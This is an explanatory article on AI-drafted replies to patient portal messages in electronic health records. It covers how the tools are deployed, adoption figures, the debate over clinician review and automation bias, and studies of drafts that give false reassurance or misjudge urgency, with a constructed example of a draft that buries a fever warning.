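# Risks of AI-Drafted Messages to Patients in Electronic Health Records: False Reassurance, Unclear Communication and Loss of Trust

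## How AI-written messages reach patients

AI-drafted patient messages are replies to patients' medical questions that a large language model (a program that generates text from written instructions) writes in a clinic's or hospital's software. Most commonly, a doctor, nurse or other member of the care team reads the draft, edits or discards it, and sends the reply under their own name. Health systems in the United States began using these drafts in 2023, mainly to cope with a growing number of messages. Critics worry that fluent but incorrect drafts could confuse patients, weaken their trust in their care team, or reassure those who need urgent care.

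### Portals, in-baskets and the growth in messages

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic keeps its patients' records and its staff do much of their work. Patients see part of it through a patient portal, a website or app where they read test results and write to their care team. One widely used portal is MyChart, made by Epic Systems, the largest EHR vendor in the United States. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), portal messaging has spread since about 2010, supported by federal incentives for electronic records. By 2021, 92% of US hospitals offered it, according to ONC, the federal health-technology office.

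A patient's message arrives in the in-basket, the clinician's inbox inside the EHR. Staff handle it alongside prescription requests, notes of phone calls and much else, and it often goes to a pool that several of them share. Emory Healthcare, a large system in Atlanta, gets about 16,500 messages a day, of which some 8,000 are patients' requests for medical advice (Snider, 2026).

*Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters* (Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues, 2026) analysed Epic records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics and found that the number of messages written per patient rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. The annual rate went from 0.99 to 2.50 messages per patient (HealthDay, 2026), and from 2.2 to 5.4 among patients who write at all (HIT Consultant, 2026). The number of patients with an active Epic record also grew, from 94 million to 140 million,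 so the total volume of messages rose even faster.

Clinicians' other work fell little as messages increased. Phone calls declined by 6%, and office visits returned to their usual two or three a year per patient, according to NYU Langone Health, where the study's lead researchers work. Medicare has billing codes only for portal exchanges that involve a medical decision and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. Much of the rest is extra work, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links it to long hours and burnout. AI drafting was meant to ease this problem.

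### From message to reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pilot at Stanford Health Care in the summer of 2023. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the written instruction that a language model works from. The system added the patient's message, some items from the record and the last clinic note to the prompt, then sent it all to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, which wrote the draft.

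The prompt also affects the style of the model's drafts. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes five prompts shortlisted at UW Health in Wisconsin. All five told the model to act as a helpful primary care provider, not to bring in other physicians, and to use a positive or optimistic tone. UW Health could set prompts only for the whole system, so a psychiatrist and a dermatologist got drafts in the same style. Epic fixed the model's other settings, including a cap on output length.

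A draft is useful only if it arrives before the clinician opens the message. At UC San Diego Health, drafts usually appeared in under a minute, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). If no draft appeared within four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered during Stanford's pilot, 75% had an AI draft. Another 20% were excluded because they were not in English, had an attachment or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Technical limits prevented drafts for the remaining 5%.

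The clinician sees the patient's message with the draft beside it and two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". The first opens the draft as editable text. Tai-Seale and colleagues print some drafts next to the replies physicians sent. In one example, a patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The draft included a sentence welcoming the news about the knee and mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept that sentence, deleted the rest, and wrote that without a fall or a blow, an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first.

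The three published accounts describe no check other than the clinician's reading of the draft before sending it. The person who reads it may not be a doctor. At a health system that the American Medical Association profiled in *Never terse, always on*, nurses and other staff use the drafts to handle most messages and pass on those that need a physician's decision.

Health systems differ on whether they tell patients that AI helped write a message. UC San Diego added a line by default stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI might be used but did not label individual messages.

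### What the model sees of the chart

In these pilots, the model received only the items that each health system had chosen in advance. It could not open the chart to look for more, as a clinician can when unsure about a message. The items differed a good deal between pilots.

Stanford's included the patient's name, age, department and allergies along with the last clinic note. UW Health's could also draw in medications and laboratory results. Ohio State University's medical center, which tested Epic's tool in 2023 and 2024 with the older GPT-3.5, gave the model much less. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, list what it received:

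| Type of message | What the Ohio State model could see |
|---|---|
| All messages | Preferred name, pharmacy |
| General messages | Also age, allergies, future appointments |
| Clerical messages (paperwork, medications, test results) | Also outpatient medications, employer's name, test results from the last 2,922 hours (about four months) |

The model received no clinic notes. Lee and colleagues attributed these limits to privacy concerns, the model's price per unit of text and caps on how far back its input could go. As a result, a question about a new symptom, which would count as a general message, reached the model without the patient's medication list or recent results.

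In a hypothetical case, a woman who had her knee replaced two weeks ago writes to her primary care clinic. She says her calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday and asks whether she should keep icing it. She does not mention the operation because she assumes the clinic knows. A swollen calf soon after leg surgery can mean a blood clot, and someone should examine it the same day. With Stanford's set of data, the model would have her last clinic note, which might predate the surgery. With Ohio State's, it would have her age, allergies and upcoming appointments, and could infer an operation only if one of those appointments indicated it. The operation would be in her chart, where the person reviewing the draft could find it in a few clicks.

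The sets of information given to the model have probably grown since then. In April 2025, Epic's product list included a feature, planned for the end of that year, to gather medications, results and other details relevant to answering a message (Epic, 2025). Local sites still partly decide what information the model receives, and findings about drafts from prompts with little information may not hold for drafts from fuller ones.

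### Adoption since 2023

Epic and Microsoft announced their collaboration on 17 April 2023. Microsoft (2023) named UC San Diego Health, UW Health and Stanford Health Care among the first organisations to deploy automatic drafting, and UW Health's study period began before the end of the month. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, later told a user conference that 150 health systems and medical groups were using the tool and that it produced a million drafts a month (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*).

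*Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports the newest figure, from a survey of executives at 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. It found that 36% of the systems had adopted AI-drafted replies to patient messages, up 80% from a year earlier, which implies about 20% in 2025. The share using them could be somewhat lower, because HIT Consultant describes the survey's headline number as counting systems that plan to implement AI as well as those that already have.

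The share of physicians who use the drafts is smaller. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 19% said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. Both figures can be right because a health system can count as an adopter after switching the tool on in a few clinics, nurses answer many of the messages, and clinicians who have drafts often ignore them. In one New York deployment, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Much higher figures, such as Epic's statement that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, count every kind of AI in the record and are weak evidence of how many use it for messages.

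Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami was among the first to deploy a version of the tool that drafts in Spanish, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Not ‘built in a vacuum’*. This begins to fill a gap left by the early pilots. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, announced in September that its clinicians were using Epic's AI to draft notes explaining laboratory and imaging results. These notes are not replies to patients' questions, and the draft may be the patient's first explanation of what a result means.

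### Who checks the text

AI-written text now enters patient messaging in three ways, one of which is drafting messages for clinicians. The three differ most in who reads the text before it is used.

Clinicians, rather than patients, read the AI drafts, and health systems strongly emphasize this. WashU's doctors share an Epic record with BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, and the two organizations together receive more than five million messages a year. WashU stresses that the AI never sends anything to a patient by itself. The message that goes out is best described as an AI-assisted reply, since the clinician may keep all of the draft or only one sentence.

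A newer kind of tool helps patients write their messages. Vanderbilt Health, in Nashville, began introducing one in phases on 1 April 2026, starting with a single primary care clinic. A patient who selects "medical question" in the portal can choose to answer a few follow-up questions, and the assistant then drafts a more detailed message. The patient can stop the questions at any point, edit the draft, or send the original message unchanged. The assistant uses a model from OpenAI. With each question, the system supplies the model with Vanderbilt's protocols for sorting and routing patients, along with national nursing guidelines, so that the questions are similar to those a nurse would ask. The assistant does not give medical advice. Vanderbilt plans to make it the default way to write a message, though patients will still be able to send their own words.

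When an AI assistant helps a patient write a message, the patient checks the text. She knows her symptoms better than anyone, but may not know which of them matter. A woman with a sore calf might mention her recent knee replacement if the assistant asked about operations, and both the clinician and any model drafting the reply would then see it. If the assistant asked about something else, the message could be longer and tidier but still leave out the operation.

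In the last arrangement, a portal assistant answers the patient directly, without a clinician reading the answer first. Epic's Ask Emmie (described in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, 2026) and Oracle's portal assistant both work this way.

### Terms for what can go wrong

Acuity is how urgently a patient's condition needs attention. The sore calf is a high-acuity problem, but it seems low-acuity because the patient asks about ice.

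A message gives false reassurance when it leads a patient to think a problem is less serious or less urgent than it is. Suppose the draft tells the woman that some soreness is common, that she can keep icing the leg, and that she should mention the soreness at her next visit. This advice would suit most people with a sore calf, but it could leave her waiting for days with a clot.

Whether the draft does any harm depends on the person who reviews it, and both automation bias and anchoring can keep that person from correcting it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a nurse with forty messages left to answer may find the draft sensible and kind and send it without opening the chart. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen, and it can affect even a reviewer who checks the draft properly. The nurse might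 open the chart and notice the operation, but still edit the draft instead of starting again. She adds a line asking the patient to call if the swelling gets worse, but leaves in the advice to wait for the next visit. If she had written the reply from scratch, she might have told the patient to come in that day.

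## The case against and the case for AI-drafted messages

Much of the argument over AI drafts concerns busy clinicians, such as a nurse with forty messages left to answer. Critics expect her to rely on the draft instead of deciding for herself what the patient should do. Supporters reply that without a draft she might send one curt line or answer two days later. Epic and other vendors base their argument on patients who don't write to the clinic because they have already asked ChatGPT.

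### The critics: a draft shapes the decision

Danielle Bitterman, a radiation oncologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and her co-authors made the critics' case early, after a simulation in which oncologists edited GPT-4's drafts to cancer patients. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, argue roughly as follows:

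1. A draft influences what the clinician decides to tell the patient, as well as how the clinician words it.
2. A minority of drafts would do serious harm if nobody corrected them.
3. Human review is a weak safeguard, and it weakens as clinicians come to trust the tool.

They conclude that health systems should evaluate these tools as rigorously as any software that counts as a medical device.

In support of the first premise, they point out that the oncologists' edited replies were more similar to the drafts than to the replies the same doctors had written unaided. The doctors also agreed with one another more. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to phrase their own. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, included a more favourable explanation in its account of the study, that the doctors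 may have kept the drafts' educational passages because they found them valuable. Agreement is also not necessarily bad. Five nurses who would have given the woman with the sore calf five different answers might now all give her the same one, which is an improvement if that answer is to come in today.

The third premise has support from outside the study of patient messages. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying on human vigilance to keep medical AI safe. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a "vigilance decrement", in which people checking a system that rarely errs pay less attention and miss the few errors it makes. Time pressure and heavy workloads also make automation bias more likely. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management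 Into Patient Safety Reporting* that people are generally poor at this kind of checking, citing a simulation in which most physicians missed an error in an AI-written message.

Even if better models do not make reviewers more careful, patients will not necessarily end up worse off. Suppose one draft in 100 is dangerous and reviewers miss half of the dangerous drafts. One message in 200 then reaches a patient with a dangerous error. If a better model produces one dangerous draft in 1,000 and reviewers stop checking altogether, one message in 1,000 does. The share of dangerous messages rises only if reviewers' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks.

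The critics' conclusion about medical devices is the part of their view that matters most in practice, and some hospitals reject it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch team states that its drafting tool falls outside Europe's Medical Device Regulation because it has no medical purpose and gives no clinical decision support. The team adds that a clinician always reviews the output. Chen and colleagues' first premise casts doubt on the claim about decision support, because if clinicians take their assessment from the draft, it works as decision support whatever its makers intended.

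Bitterman does not want hospitals to abandon the tools, which Mass General Brigham was piloting when the study came out. She calls a human in the loop "an essential safety step" but says it is not enough alone. She also wants systems that monitor the models' quality, training for the clinicians who supervise them, and better understanding of AI among patients. In *ChatGPT-4 not reliable in cancer patient messaging*, AuntMinnie's 2024 report on the study, she called AI patient messaging "experimental" and asked for separate evaluations of the model, the human and the two working together. A model that passes a medical exam could still perform poorly when working with a clinician.

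Other critics worry more about the relationship between doctor and patient. Pinder (2024) quotes a New York Times report in which officials at several health systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients that AI had helped write their messages. A patient who takes a kind sentence as a sign of her doctor's attention may feel deceived when she learns that AI drafted it, even if the medical advice was sound.

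### The early adopters: compare drafts with real replies

The teams that ran early pilots at UC San Diego, Stanford and NYU Langone start from the premise that, without a draft, patients often get a short reply from someone with little time, a late reply, or none. Paul Testa, NYU Langone's chief medical information officer, has written that physicians there commonly receive more than 150 in-basket messages a day, according to NYU Langone Health. Timothy Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, says in NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) that a load of roughly 500 messages a week keeps physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m.

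The second premise is that drafts add explanation and warmth that hurried people leave out. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, had primary care physicians rate AI and human replies without knowing which was which. When the physicians marked a human reply down, they more often called it incomplete or objected to its tone, and a few described rudeness. Small and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain the difference in tone. UC San Diego makes the same point about fatigue, which affects doctors at the end of a long day but doesn't affect the software.

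Some early users thought drafts could also make replies more cautious. One physician in UC San Diego's pilot told Tai-Seale and colleagues that clinicians sometimes feel pressed to handle everything through the portal, and that the drafts often rightly recommended seeing the patient in person. Another physician disliked this advice because their clinic served people with several illnesses and difficult living conditions, who needed urgent help and had little use for a future appointment. For the woman with the sore calf, "please schedule a visit" could be good advice, or it could delay her care by a week.

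The third premise is that a clinician remains responsible for the reply. A clinician in Stanford's pilot told Garcia and colleagues that the tool helped translate medical understanding into language for patients. In this account, the judgement comes first and the draft only helps to express it, but Chen and colleagues suspect the opposite. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians spent longer reading once they had drafts, and suggest that some of the extra time may have gone into looking for errors. Reading two texts may also just take longer than reading one.

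Critics answer that making clinicians responsible for errors does not make them able to find them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that having clinicians check AI output moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Following the tool could mean needless treatment, while overruling it means extra paperwork, and liability if the tool was right. A message draft is easier to overrule than a cancer warning, since nobody asks the nurse to justify pressing "Start Blank Reply", but the complaint about shifting responsibility still applies. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), says that assistive AI risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

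The early adopters' first premise, that clinicians are too rushed to write good replies, also supports the case against AI drafts, because clinicians that rushed may not have time to check them. One of the UC San Diego physicians who rated the drafts most highly worried about missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload.

Checking drafts properly also takes time. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist at Dartmouth who studies AI drafts with Burdick, warns in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Burdick guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefit only once physicians need to change less than 30% of the text. Garcia and colleagues partly answer this concern by suggesting that editing may tire people less than writing, even when it takes as long.

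### The vendors: patients are already asking chatbots

Epic argues that patients are safer asking medical questions of an assistant inside the portal than of a general chatbot. Many already ask chatbots. OpenAI said in early 2026 that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask it something about health each week, according to TechTarget. Those chatbots often lack the patient's history, and most fall outside HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical information. An assistant inside the portal can read the chart, falls under HIPAA and can book the visit it recommends.

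Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, says in MedCity News' *What does Epic’s Chief Medical Officer Think About ChatGPT Health?* that a patient should not have to explain that she has had knee surgery, because Epic's assistant, Emmie, can work from the exact operation in her record. If Emmie does this reliably, it would have the detail that the woman with the sore calf left out of her message. Trevor Berceau, who directs research and development at Epic, told TechTarget that access to the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but he gave no figures.

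Vendors also compare using the assistant with getting no care at all. Allon Bloch is chief executive of K Health, which built a chatbot for Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. In the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*, Bloch grants that such a system will make mistakes, but says that doctors do too and that a patient who avoids seeing a doctor because of a long wait could fare much worse. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, considers the assistants a net gain when clinics are closed but asks how hospitals will monitor them.

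The claim about the chart has weakened somewhat since Epic began developing Emmie, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced in January 2026 that people could connect their medical records to their chatbots as well. Gerhart responds by citing privacy, doubts about the business model of a free product, and Emmie's ability to act inside the health system. None of these points shows that Emmie's medical answers are better. Millenson, in *Epic’s “Emmie” Chatbot Enhances the Patient Voice*, grants that the assistant does useful things for patients but sees it as designed first for the hospitals and medical groups that pay Epic. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins would hold any tool that influences patients' decisions to the same standard as other clinical tools, which extends the critics' demand to the portal assistant.

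Weak human review can also be an argument for removing the reviewer. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises proposals by Price, who thinks that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight. In the short term, Price wants clinicians to have clear, limited roles in checking AI. In the long term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision by a clinician. Price accepts much of the critics' diagnosis but reaches a conclusion closer to Epic's position, provided that the tool passes the regulators' evaluation.

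Burdick, who is part of the effort to build better drafts, disagrees with Epic. In July 2026, Burdick told Dartmouth, "I don't foresee a time when the portal can respond" without a clinician editing first. One exchange from the Dartmouth research helps explain why. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

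Preum says that models tend to give an explanation when a clinician would first ask a question. This is a strong reason for review now, but a weaker reason to think review will always be necessary, because Preum's team is already training models to ask better questions and Epic says that Emmie can ask follow-up questions. Burdick's project, PortalPal, also uses AI to question patients. In Dartmouth's *AI Helps Streamline Patient Portal Messages* (2025), Burdick says that a clinician would still see and handle every message.

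### What evidence would settle

These disputes are harder to resolve because people have not yet agreed on what a good reply is. Garcia and colleagues note that neither clinicians nor patients have a reference standard for replies, and in the study by Small and colleagues, physicians who rated the same replies often disagreed. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found no consensus on how to evaluate drafts. Evidence on six questions could still change the debate.

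1. How often do drafts misjudge urgency? The early adopters' case gains if dangerous drafts are no more common than dangerous replies from busy clinicians to the same messages. The critics' case gains if they are more common, especially where an urgent problem looks routine.

2. Do reviewers notice? A high catch rate among clinicians doing their ordinary work, months after the tool arrived, would answer the critics' third premise. A rate that fell with experience would confirm it. If reviewers caught almost nothing from the start, the safety of the message would depend on the model, as Price's long-term proposal assumes.

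3. Do patients understand the messages? Physicians have done much of the judging so far, and Small and colleagues warn that complex language could burden patients who read less well. If patients can say what they should do next at least as accurately after an AI-assisted reply as after a human one, that favours the early adopters. If they miss the instruction among the explanations, it favours the critics.

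4. Does trust fall? Eleni Linos of Stanford told Digital Health Insights that patients were more satisfied with replies written with AI's help, which supports the early adopters. Their case would be stronger if patients kept that preference, and their confidence in their own doctor, after learning about the AI. A lasting loss of confidence would support the critics, and so would patients holding back symptoms from a care team they no longer trusted.

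5. What happens without review? Epic's argument needs its assistant to direct urgent cases to care more reliably than the chatbots patients would otherwise use. Burdick's view gains if clinicians who read the same conversations would often have changed the advice in ways that mattered. Under Epic's current design the care team cannot see the chats, so someone would have to arrange that comparison deliberately.

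6. Has harm appeared in live use? Injuries or delayed treatment that investigators traced to a draft would favour the critics, particularly if a clinician had approved the message. A lack of reported harm favours the early adopters only to the extent that someone looked for it. Garcia and colleagues reported no adverse safety signals at Stanford, but the outcomes they set out to measure were use of the drafts, time, usability and clinicians' well-being.

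## False reassurance and misjudged urgency in AI drafts

Critics who argue that AI drafts can be dangerous rely mainly on a simulation that Chen and colleagues ran with oncologists. The drafts that most worried the doctors usually misjudged how urgent the patient's condition was, or failed to convey the urgency, rather than getting a medical fact wrong.

### The oncology simulation

The study took place in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital. GPT-4 generated 100 cases, each with a patient's message and a short chart summary, and Bitterman edited them to make them realistic. The summaries gave age, diagnosis, other illnesses, treatments, medications and the latest oncology visit. In a separate session, GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message.

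Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each, as they would in their own clinics. They then received 26 messages with drafts by GPT-4, without being told who had written them, and edited each draft until they would be willing to send it. Two doctors answered each of 56 cases and one doctor answered each of the other 44, for a total of 156 replies at each stage.

After each edit, the doctor filled in a short survey about the original draft. The doctors reported a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 surveys (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). They still said in 77% of the surveys that the draft had made them more efficient. According to the study's preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), they considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes.

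The wording of the survey questions, which the preprint includes, makes the 7.1% less alarming than it sounds. One question asked how likely the unedited draft was to cause harm, and the doctors chose "low" in 128 of the 156 surveys. Another asked how bad any harm would be. The 11 answers of "severe" and the one of "death" come from this second question, so they may include drafts that the doctor thought were unlikely to cause harm. The 11 answers may also concern fewer than 11 drafts, because two doctors rated many of the drafts.

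The invented patients were probably sicker than most people who write to a clinic. The doctors thought the patient was having a severe medical event in 22% of cases at one stage and about a third at the other. An ordinary in-basket, with refill requests and appointment questions, would give a model fewer chances to miss an emergency. But GPT-4 had a clear summary of the relevant chart for every case, while Ohio State's live system gave its model less to work with.

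### How an accurate draft can mislead

Chen and colleagues labelled every reply for ten kinds of content to see how the drafts differed from the doctors' own replies. The drafts less often included instructions to come in, urgently or not, and less often included statements of what the clinician would do, such as order a test or prescribe a drug. They more often included long explanations of the condition, suggestions for things to do at home, and instructions for what to do if the problem got worse.

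The labelling rules help explain why this mix can be dangerous. A reply counted as recommending an urgent visit only if it sent the patient to urgent care or the emergency department, or told them to come to the clinic that day. "Come in if it gets worse" counted as a contingency plan. A contingency plan leaves the patient to judge when the problem has become urgent, and implies that it isn't urgent yet.

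One of the study's sample cases shows the pattern in a mild form. A 55-year-old man, two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer, wrote that a week of fatigue was making daily tasks hard and asked whether he should worry. GPT-4's draft described fatigue as not uncommon, gave five tips on rest, exercise and diet, and suggested speaking to his oncologist if the fatigue became unmanageable. The doctor also called the fatigue normal, but first asked what other symptoms he had and which tasks he was struggling with.

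The next example is constructed, and the stakes are higher. A woman on chemotherapy for breast cancer writes that she has had a temperature of 101°F (38.3°C) since last night and feels worn out. She asks whether she can take Tylenol before her infusion on Thursday. Chemotherapy can leave a patient with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, so she needs emergency assessment now. A hurried oncologist might write:

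> Please don't wait on this. A fever during chemo can mean a serious infection. Go to the emergency department now and tell them you're on chemo. I'll call ahead.

An AI draft with the faults that Chen and colleagues describe might look like this:

> Thank you for reaching out, and I'm sorry you're not feeling well. Tiredness and fever can both occur during chemotherapy and have several possible causes, including the treatment itself, a viral illness or another infection. Chemotherapy can lower your white blood cell count, which makes it harder for your body to fight germs. To stay comfortable, drink plenty of fluids, rest when you need to and wear light clothing. Tylenol can help lower a fever, but please do not take more than the dose on the label. It also helps to wash your hands often and avoid people who are unwell. Keep a record of your temperature so we can review it on Thursday. If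 your temperature is 100.4°F or higher, or if you develop chills or shortness of breath, please call us right away or go to the nearest emergency department. We look forward to seeing you at your appointment.

The draft's medical information is largely accurate, including why infections are a risk and what temperature counts as an emergency. But the patient's temperature is already above that threshold, and she has to notice this herself. The warning comes in the second-to-last sentence, after advice to rest, drink fluids and bring her notes on Thursday. If she takes the Tylenol first, her temperature may fall below 100.4°F and the warning will no longer seem to apply to her. Under the study's labelling rules, the draft contains education, self-care advice and a contingency plan, but no recommendation of an urgent visit.

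A reviewer could fix most of this by adding one sentence at the top. Chen and colleagues found that the oncologists in the simulation did make such repairs, tending to delete phrases like "it is important" and add ones like "to come in". But if the reviewer adds the instruction and leaves the rest unchanged, the message will tell the patient to go to the emergency department and still mention looking forward to seeing her on Thursday.

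### What the doctors kept

The doctors edited GPT-4's drafts lightly overall, which is the study's evidence of anchoring. The drafts averaged 169 words and the AI-assisted replies 160, compared with 34 for the doctors' unaided replies. The AI-assisted replies' mix of content differed clearly from that of the unaided replies (p < 0.0001) but not significantly from that of the drafts (p = 0.81). The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the AI-assisted replies and the drafts had the same mix of content, but their similar lengths also suggest light editing.

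The evidence is weaker on the most important decision, whether to send someone for urgent care. The researchers had two sets of replies to compare for the cases that two doctors answered. AI-assisted replies recommended urgent visits less often than unaided replies, but the difference was statistically significant in only one set (p = 0.018, against 0.177 in the other). The changes in self-care advice, contingency plans and promised clinical actions were significant in both.

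The set-up may also have exaggerated the anchoring, because the doctors' task was to modify the draft. In a real in-basket, clinicians who dislike a draft can choose "Start Blank Reply", and the low utilisation rates in early pilots show that they often do.

The other sign of anchoring was that the doctors agreed more with one another. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two people with the agreement that chance would produce:

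κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two doctors each tell 20 of the same 100 patients to come in. If they picked those patients at random, on average they would both tell 4 patients to come in and both leave out that advice for 64, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5.

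Average kappa rose from 0.10 for the unaided replies to 0.52 for the AI-assisted ones. For the two doctors in the example, that would be a rise from agreeing on about 71 patients to agreeing on about 85. The average hides large differences between kinds of content, which the preprint lists separately:

| Content of the reply | Kappa, unaided replies | Kappa, AI-assisted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
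| Questions to the patient | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Contingency plan | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Self-care advice | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Non-urgent visit | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Urgent visit | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Average of all categories | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Agreement between doctors rose most on the explanatory text that the drafts supplied but fell on urgent visits, possibly because some doctors added an urgent instruction to a draft that lacked one and others did not. A few edits could also have changed the figure substantially, since there were only 56 pairs of replies and probably few recommended urgent care. Still, the average does not show that drafts made doctors agree more on which patients needed to be seen that day.

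Unaided replies can be safe and still have low agreement, measured by kappa, because two doctors who each write 34 words will leave out different things. More agreement helps when the shared answer is right. But doctors who write separately tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague who sees the patient next may correct. If they all start from the same model's draft, a mistake in it can reach every patient with the same problem.

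### Results from other specialties

Most studies in other specialties measured whether a draft was good enough to send, a stricter test than whether it was safe. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Urology Patient In-Basket Messages* (Scott, Muncey and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 100 real messages from one urologist's inbox. Five urologists judged 47% of the replies acceptable to send. They accepted 56% of the replies to easy questions and 34% of the replies to difficult ones. But they saw little or no potential for harm, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ChatGPT shows promise in answering patients' questions to urologists* (2024). They rated the replies 4.0 out of 5 on average for accuracy and lower for completeness and helpfulness.

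Another urology study, *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, compared two chatbots with four urologists on 20 common questions about an enlarged prostate. Experts found the chatbots about as accurate as the urologists and more complete.

Hu and colleagues summarise two further studies in which the quality of GPT-4's answers varied with the question. In vascular surgery, GPT-4 answered all 20 simple or administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of 20 complex questions about chronic vein disease. Across nine ophthalmology subspecialties, specialists found between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's answers appropriate as replies to patients, and between 56% and 100% appropriate as text for a patient information website. The inappropriate answers generally made unsuitable recommendations, gave wrong information or left information out.

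These results suggest that a health system could reduce its risk by using drafts only for easy questions. That would help with messages that are obviously complicated, but it would do less for the woman who asks whether to keep icing her sore calf, because her question looks easy.

### Whether human replies are safer

Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the doctors' unaided replies for harm, although a doctor's 34-word reply can also miss an emergency. It is therefore unclear from the 7.1% figure whether drafts are more dangerous than what patients get now.

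Two eye-care studies rated human and AI replies on the same scale. Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, took 200 questions from an online forum where ophthalmologists answer the public. Eight other ophthalmologists rated the original answers and answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without knowing which was which. They saw a risk of severe or vision-threatening harm in 3.4% of ratings of the human answers and 2.9% of ratings of the chatbot's. They saw a risk of harm of any degree in about 18% of ratings for both.

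This is useful evidence against treating human replies as a harmless baseline. But the doctors on the forum were volunteers answering strangers, and like the model, they could not see the patients' charts. Usually only the model has this limitation, since an ophthalmologist replying to her own patient would know more about the case.

Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions*, got a result less favourable to AI. Thirteen retina specialists wrote their own answers to common questions and then edited answers from GPT-4. Five specialists rated the results for safety:

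| Type of answer | Any possible harm | Death or severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's own | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, unedited | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4, edited by a specialist | 14% | 2% |

The edited answers scored highest for quality, but worse than the specialists' own answers on every safety measure except missing content. Tailor and colleagues suggest length is the likely reason. The edited answers averaged 290 words, compared with 139 for the specialists' own, and a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear.

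The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Each type of answer received about 50 safety ratings, so "2%" represents roughly one rating. The edited and unedited answers also came from different GPT-4 outputs, so the higher figure for the edited answers does not show that editing made them worse. The 21 questions were general, such as whether exercise is good for the eyes, and few involved emergencies that an answer could miss.

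One of the errors that Tailor and colleagues describe is a clear case of false reassurance. A model gave three months as the usual interval between eye injections. A patient who had missed an appointment could read that, decide it was safe to wait, and lose vision that treatment might have saved.

### Drafts that send too many patients in

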